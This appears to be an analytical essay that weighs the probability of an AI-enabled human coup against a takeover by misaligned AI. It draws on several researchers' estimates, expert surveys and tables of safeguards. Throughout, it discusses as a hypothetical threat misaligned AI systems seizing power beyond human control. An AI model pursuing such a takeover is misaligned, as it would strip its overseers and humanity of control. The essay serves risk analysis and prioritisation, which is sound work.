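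Greenblatt's figures also show how optimistic Davidson's 10% for AI takeover is. If every plan carries a risk of at least 7%, an average of 10% allows at most a 4% chance of Plan E (0.07 + 0.044 × 0.68 ≈ 0.10), and only if all the other futures carry as little risk as Plan A. Greenblatt thinks people should concentrate on Plans C and D, which would be an odd choice if he expected Plan A.

However, holding the chance of a coup at 10% is unrealistic. Under Plan E, misaligned AI takes over in three-quarters of futures, so a coup that leaves a person in charge would have to happen in 40% of the remaining quarter to reach 10% overall. That isn't absurd, because a company that makes no effort to find accidental misalignment probably isn't looking for secret loyalties either, which makes a coup more likely. But it would be a coincidence if this increase exactly offset the smaller share of futures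 in which such a coup can happen.

Suppose the chance of a coup, given no AI takeover, is 30% under Plan E and 4% under Plan A, where many outsiders are watching. The overall chance of a coup is then 0.25 × 30% = 7.5% under Plan E and 0.93 × 4% ≈ 3.7% under Plan A. AI takeover is now more likely than a coup under both plans, by a factor of ten under Plan E and about two under Plan A. Under Plan B, a coup could be more likely than AI takeover, because a president who takes charge of AI development to make it safe also gains control of it.

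In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a detailed proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), co-author Daniel Kokotajlo described a deal between the United States and China to ban runaway acceleration of AI research and delay superintelligence until 2040. Developers would publish nearly everything about how they train their models, and companies in many countries could catch up with the leaders. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked that it did so.

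The plan is meant to reduce both risks. Slower progress gives researchers more time for alignment, and publishing the training methods lets outsiders see what values a company is training into its AI. Kokotajlo still gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe under the plan. That is roughly twice Greenblatt's 7% for AI takeover, though total catastrophe may include more than AI takeover. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of anything like the plan happening at 5% to 20%.

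A deal like this requires governments to monitor the world's computing power, and they could misuse that authority. In the LessWrong discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the plan's defenders conceded that the two governments could start with the plan and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but argued that the same is true of the alternatives and that this plan at least spreads frontier AI among more companies and countries. That is a good argument against a government-run race, but a weaker one for someone who thinks governments would otherwise leave AI alone.

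The deal could also collapse. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz reports that Davidson worries unused computing power would build up during the pause. If the race then resumed, AI would improve even faster than it would have without the deal, giving people less time to prevent either kind of takeover. The plan calls for destroying the new data centres if the deal fails. It is hard to say whether governments would do this just when they had stopped trusting each other.

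### Safeguards that somebody wants to remove

Someone plotting a coup has a reason to dismantle safeguards, and Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of them. Almost nobody wants misaligned AI to take over, so although companies may drop safeguards against it to save money or time, they have no reason to do so to help it take over. Safeguards against coups should therefore fail more often when people need them.

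A company can adopt a policy faster than a government can pass a law, but its chief executive can cancel the policy just as quickly, while a law is harder to repeal. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI may move too fast for political institutions.

Suppose a safeguard would stop 70% of takeovers of either kind if it were still in place when needed. Suppose also that it has a 90% chance of being adopted as company policy and a 30% chance of being adopted as law. If the threat is misaligned AI, the policy would stay in place 70% of the time and the law 90%. If the threat is a coup by the company's own chief executive, the policy would stay in place only 20% of the time and the law 80%.

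| Safeguard | Cut in AI takeover | Cut in coups | New ratio of coup to AI takeover, from 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 44% | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 ≈ 13% | 1.6 to 1 |
| Law | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 19% | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 17% | About 1 to 1 |

In this example, a world that relies on voluntary policies becomes safer overall, but a larger share of the remaining danger comes from people. The difference would be smaller if a misaligned AI already ran the company's research, because the AI could also remove the policy.

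Forethought has two replies to the worry that leaders will remove safeguards. First, leaders may start to consider a coup only when they see a clear opportunity, so a safeguard put in place early can keep them from wanting to remove it. Second, leaders who don't yet know who will end up with the most powerful AI have good reason to support limits on all leaders, though this reason gets weaker as one company or country pulls ahead.

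The table compares the likely effects of each measure with the situation in 2025, when there were several developers and few rules.

| Measure | Coup by the company route | Coup by the head-of-state route | Misaligned AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules against helping with a coup | Less likely, unless executives rewrite them | Less likely, if the government's models follow them | Less likely, if the training works |
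| Limits on unrestricted models | Much less likely | Little change without similar limits in government contracts | Slightly less likely |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Much less likely | Little change, or more likely if the military automates faster | Less likely |
| Disclosure to the president's officials only | Less likely | More likely | Less likely |
| Disclosure to legislators, auditors and employees too | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |
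| Frontier AI for courts, legislatures and evaluators | Less likely | Slightly less likely | Could go either way |
| Military AI that obeys the law, with divided command | Slightly less likely | Much less likely | Slightly less likely |
| One central project with weak checks | More likely, from inside the project | More likely | Could go either way |
| One central project with strong checks | Less likely | Less likely, while the checks last | Probably less likely |
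| Several projects with strong regulation | Much less likely | Less likely, if the president doesn't control the regulator | Less likely |

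## Other estimates and doubts about the numbers

Most of the probabilities in this debate come from Davidson and others who write for Forethought. Few people elsewhere have estimated the probability of both a human coup using AI and a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who have compared the two disagree on which is more likely.

### Higher estimates of AI takeover

In an online discussion in 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, three and a half times Davidson's figure. He gave no probability for a coup. For the two to be equally likely, humans would have to seize power in 35 / 65 ≈ 54% of the futures in which AI doesn't take over. The table compares that with two estimates of human takeover that also assume AI doesn't take over.

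| Human takeover, given no AI takeover | Across all futures | Ratio of human takeover to AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, lowest: 2% | 1.3% | 0.04 to 1 |
| AI Futures Project, highest: 20% | 13% | 0.4 to 1 |
| nonplus: 23% | 15% | 0.4 to 1 |
| Needed for equal likelihood: 54% | 35% | 1 to 1 |

The AI Futures Project considered only chief executives, so adding heads of state would raise its figures. But nonplus included heads of state and covered a whole century, and that estimate was still less than half the probability required for the equal-likelihood claim to be true. Someone who agrees with Shlegeris could still accept the claim if they expect many coup leaders to later lose power to their own AI, since those futures count as both a human coup and an AI takeover.

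Shlegeris said he mostly agreed with Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. In it, Greenblatt counts an event as a takeover only if misaligned AI systems that no human group controls seize effectively all power, and do so by means other than honest trade with people. If Shlegeris had the same definition in mind, his 35% is for a much bigger event than a coup in one country, and it doesn't include an AI seizing only the United States.

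The same notes contain two figures that are easy to mistake for probabilities of takeover. Greenblatt guesses that if AI took over, about half of all living people would die, and there would be a 25% chance of human extinction. Combined with Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover, the 25% figure implies about a 9% chance of extinction. A reader who compared that 9% with a 10% chance of a coup might think the risks were about equal, when on the same estimates AI takeover is 3.5 times as likely as a coup. This mistake is probably common, because many well-known estimates of AI risk are about extinction.

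A commenter on Forethought's April 2025 post believed that most people who have thought a lot about AI risk put the chance of AI takeover above 10%. If so, Davidson's 10% is low for the field, and many others in it could accept his whole argument about coups but still reject the claim that a coup is as likely as an AI takeover.

### People who have compared the two

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and used to help run Open Philanthropy, comes closest to Davidson's view. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he guessed that a human takeover is less likely than an AI takeover, but "maybe not by that much". He sees both as versions of one danger, in which whoever has the most access to AI that automates scientific research quickly becomes more powerful than everyone else.

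He gave no numbers, but his other remarks narrow the range a little. He thinks a human takeover would be at least as bad as an AI takeover and probably worse, because people are more likely to be vindictive. He also thinks misalignment is probably the bigger problem overall. If a human takeover were 25% worse, it would have to be less than 0.8 times as likely as an AI takeover for misalignment to be the bigger problem.

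Karnofsky was also talking about a different event, in which someone takes over the whole world and rules it badly. Davidson's figures might give the same ranking for that event. If half of American coups lead to world control and four in five of the resulting rulers govern badly, his 10% for a coup falls to 4%, well below his figure for AI takeover. Counting coups that begin in other countries would narrow the gap. So they may disagree very little. Any agreement isn't independent evidence, though, because Karnofsky said he meets Davidson to discuss the subject and expects their views to be correlated.

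Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts more weight on whether anyone can control the AI. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that if a handful of companies each run a million copies of a few very capable models, about ten "minds" will decide almost everything. But nobody has solved alignment, so nobody can yet choose those minds' values. On this view, a would-be dictator's plot can't work until someone solves alignment, whereas a misaligned AI can take over if nobody solves it in time. His team's first scenario, AI 2027, has one ending in which AI causes human extinction and another in which power becomes irreversibly concentrated, but it doesn't rank the two dangers.

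Others think the human danger is larger. In an online discussion of gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could slowly lose influence as AI replaces them, one participant gave about 40% to a broad category that included that outcome, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy. They gave 20% to scheming and 10% to a direct takeover by scheming AI after developers had taken precautions. The 40% is four times the 10%, but it includes futures in which no person ends up in charge. If a quarter of it involves a small group in control, the two risks are equal.

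### Sceptics

People who doubt that AI is dangerous can also reject the equal-likelihood claim. Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that scepticism about research on catastrophic AI risk is common even among experts. Estimates varied widely in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked specialists and people with excellent forecasting records about risks up to 2100. Excluding seven participants who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates for human extinction caused by AI ranged from about 0.0001% to 37%.

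A low estimate affects the comparison differently depending on the reason for it. Someone who thinks superhuman AI won't arrive this century should lower both probabilities by the same proportion, which leaves the ratio unchanged. But someone who expects superhuman AI to remain an obedient tool should lower only the probability of AI takeover, because an obedient tool would still be useful to a person plotting a coup.

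Some steps towards a coup also need much less than superhuman AI. 80,000 Hours cites forecasters on the website Metaculus who gave a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a lethal AI weapon with no human in the loop by 2030. A sceptic might, for example, put the chance of misaligned AI takeover at 0.01% and the chance that a leader uses such weapons in a successful coup at 0.5%, which would make the coup 50 times as likely even though both risks are low.

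### The survey before the 2026 summit

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees. The summit is a small meeting for leaders of the field that studies threats to humanity's survival and future. Among the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

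The question didn't separate human takeover from AI takeover, or either from other catastrophes. It is also unclear whether a human dictatorship counts as humanity losing power, since someone would still hold power but nearly everyone else would have lost it. A respondent who expects a 15% chance of AI takeover, a 10% chance of human takeover and no other disaster should answer 15% if a dictatorship doesn't count and 25% if it does. Respondents' comments show that they interpreted the question in different ways. One didn't count futures in which human preferences still have a major influence, and another asked how much control most of us have over our time even today.

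Survey respondents then said whether people working on these threats should put more or fewer resources into each risk, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

| Risk | Mean answer | What respondents wanted |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover | +0.78 | 43 of 59 wanted more or much more effort |
| Misaligned AI takeover | −0.14 | Slightly less effort on average, with a split by timelines |

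Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, ran a smaller poll at the same summit. He asked people to rank nine problems by where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned, power-seeking AI came second. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that those who chose to fill in the form were probably not typical.

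Both results come from asking where extra effort should go. The answer depends heavily on how much effort each problem already gets, so the results don't show that experts consider human takeover more likely. One respondent to the larger survey said that every risk listed was extremely important and that the answers mostly reflected how neglected each one was. Another wanted more work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand.

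MacAskill guesses that AI safety gets 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, as work on extreme human power concentration. A simple model shows how much that matters. Assume that each doubling of effort removes the same share of a risk, that the two problems are equally hard to make progress on, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The value of one more person is then proportional to:

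probability of the event / number of people already working on it

If 1,000 people work on AI takeover and 30 on human takeover, an extra person does more good on human takeover unless AI takeover is more than 33 times as likely. So a respondent who thought AI takeover was three times as likely should still have answered "more" for human takeover. Karnofsky similarly thinks that misalignment is probably the bigger problem but that people in his community have focused on it a little too much.

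The slightly negative average for misaligned AI is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a mean of −0.14 across 59 people totals only about −8 points, and a few different answers would have brought it to zero. A commenter also pointed out that the question was ambiguous. People who assumed a fixed budget had to propose cuts to offset the increases they wanted, while others could ask for more of everything.

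Views on how many resources should go into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI varied with when respondents expected artificial general intelligence, defined in the survey as AI that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more resources, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The second group may expect researchers to solve alignment in time, but the survey had no question about respondents' reasons.

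Expected dates for AI explained much less of the disagreement about overall risk. People who expected AI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25. Expected dates therefore account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (the square of the correlation).

### Did the summit shape the answers?

The same critic argued that the result partly reflected who was invited and what they were encouraged to read. According to the critic, the organisers invited people who already shared a set of ideas, recommended memos by some of that group's most central members, polled the guests, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. Several widely read memos had argued for giving human takeover higher priority. The critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

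The organiser who replied accepted part of this. Some talks and some of the most popular memos emphasised human takeover, and some people took the survey after reading those memos. But the organisers soon stopped choosing which memos to highlight and ranked them by attendees' votes instead. Memos about the risks of aligned AI did well in that vote, while some of the organisers' original choices did worse. The organiser also thought many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, but didn't have complete data.

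The reading list probably didn't create the majority in favor of more effort on human takeover. If 14 of the 43 people in that majority had been persuaded only by a memo, the other 29 would still be just under half of the 59 respondents. About a third of the supporters would therefore have to have been persuaded by the memos. That is possible but unlikely, because the respondents think about these risks for a living.

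The reply doesn't resolve the worry about invitations, because the attendees who voted for the memos were the people the organisers had invited. Another commenter listed groups with different views, including academic machine-learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that alignment is extremely hard. An attendee replied that about half of the listed groups were decently represented. We can't tell whether inviting the missing groups would have raised or lowered the averages, because they disagree with each other as well as with the summit's majority.

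People who attend a summit on existential risk also usually think the risk is substantial, so the 25% median is probably higher than it would be among AI researchers in general. The effect on the comparison between the two kinds of takeover is less clear, because worry about either could lead someone to attend.

### What the 2021 survey asked

An older survey, from 2021, was better designed for comparing risks. Of the 135 researchers who received it, 75 answered. They had to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, then divide 100% among five scenarios and a category for anything else.

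Asking what share of the danger comes from misaligned AI removes disagreement about how dangerous AI is overall. Suppose Clara thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe and David thinks there is a 60% chance. If both think misaligned AI would be responsible three times out of four, they give the same answer. If they were asked instead for the probability of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, Clara would say 0.75% and David 45%, which could hide their agreement about its share.

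Three of the five scenarios involved misaligned AI systems taking control of the future. The median respondent in 2021 gave these a combined 50%. The other 50% covered every other way AI could lead to a catastrophe, including a takeover by people, so the median respondent probably thought a human takeover was less likely than an AI takeover to be the cause.

That comparison covers only catastrophes, however, so it depends on how bad each kind of takeover would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose human takeover and AI takeover each have a 10% chance, but 30% of human takeovers and 90% of AI takeovers would be existential catastrophes. Human takeover would then contribute 3 percentage points of existential risk, and AI takeover 9. If one of these catastrophes happened, there would be a 75% chance that it was an AI takeover, even though the two kinds of takeover were equally likely.

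The 2021 definition was also broad enough to include futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently short of its potential. One reader noticed that it seemed to include a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built one in time. One of the survey's designers agreed that the instructions should have been clearer about such cases.

The researchers disagreed widely about the shares, even though they didn't have to say how likely a catastrophe was. At least one respondent gave each scenario 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. They were also unsure which dangers were the most likely, and their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The results are also too old to test the argument Forethought published four years later.

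### Can we compare made-up numbers?

Davidson told Filan that his figure for coups was made up, so a reader could object that comparing two such figures is pointless. There have been no AI-enabled coups or AI takeovers to check them against. Forecasters can build a track record on nearer-term questions, such as whether a G20 country will field fully autonomous weapons by 2030, but a good record there wouldn't show that they can judge whether a president would use those weapons in a coup.

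The wording of a question can also change a forecast by decades. 80,000 Hours describes a survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047. The same survey's 50% date for the automation of every occupation was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer. A difference between 10% and 15% for the two kinds of takeover may therefore be weak evidence about which is more likely.

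Replacing the numbers with words wouldn't make the judgement firmer. Karnofsky says human takeover is less likely but maybe not by much, which could mean 0.9 times as likely or half as likely. With stated probabilities, readers can at least notice that one figure covers a single country and the other may cover the whole world.

There is also good reason to trust the ratio between one person's two estimates more than the estimates themselves. A pessimist may overestimate both risks by a similar proportion, and dividing one estimate by the other removes that error. Comparing two estimates from the same person is therefore better than comparing Shlegeris's 35% for AI takeover with Davidson's 10% for coups, because the gap between those may partly reflect how pessimistic each person generally is.

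But estimates from one person can be too similar. Davidson gave his figure for AI takeover straight after his figure for coups, and the first number may have influenced the second. People also tend to round their estimates. Someone who says "10%" for anything between 7% and 15% could give that answer for both risks while thinking one is up to about twice as likely as the other.

A premise that both estimates share cancels out of their ratio, just as shared pessimism does, so uncertainty about it affects each estimate but not the comparison. Suppose the chance of superhuman AI by 2050 could reasonably be anything from 30% to 90%, and that each kind of takeover has a 12% chance if it arrives. The probability of each takeover is then between 3.6% and 10.8%, but the ratio is exactly 1 to 1 throughout that range.

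Now suppose superhuman AI is certain to arrive, but each 12% could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

| How the estimates are wrong | Coup | AI takeover | Ratio of coup to AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both too high | 4% | 4% | 1 to 1 |
| Both too low | 36% | 36% | 1 to 1 |
| Coup too low, AI takeover too high | 36% | 4% | 9 to 1 |
| Coup too high, AI takeover too low | 4% | 36% | 0.1 to 1 |

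If the errors always go in the same direction, the ratio is still reliable. If they go in opposite directions, it is less reliable than either number. If they are independent, we can treat the factor of three as the typical error in each estimate, and the typical error in the ratio is then a factor of:

3^√2 ≈ 4.7

So even independent errors make the ratio less certain than the probabilities that go into it.

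Some uncertainties would push both estimates in the same direction. If the world is careless about AI, with fewer audits and a rush to put it into armed forces, both kinds of takeover become easier. But the difficulty of alignment mostly affects the likelihood of an AI takeover, and the character of potential plotters affects only the likelihood of a coup. Informed people disagree most about these last two questions, and no survey of overall risk can resolve them.

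Dividing one risk by the other cancels the premise they share, but that premise has also become less uncertain. Carlsmith's first two premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* had a combined probability of only 52%, so dividing then removed a large source of doubt. By late 2026, most of the remaining doubt was about alignment and about what people with power would do, and dividing doesn't remove either of these.
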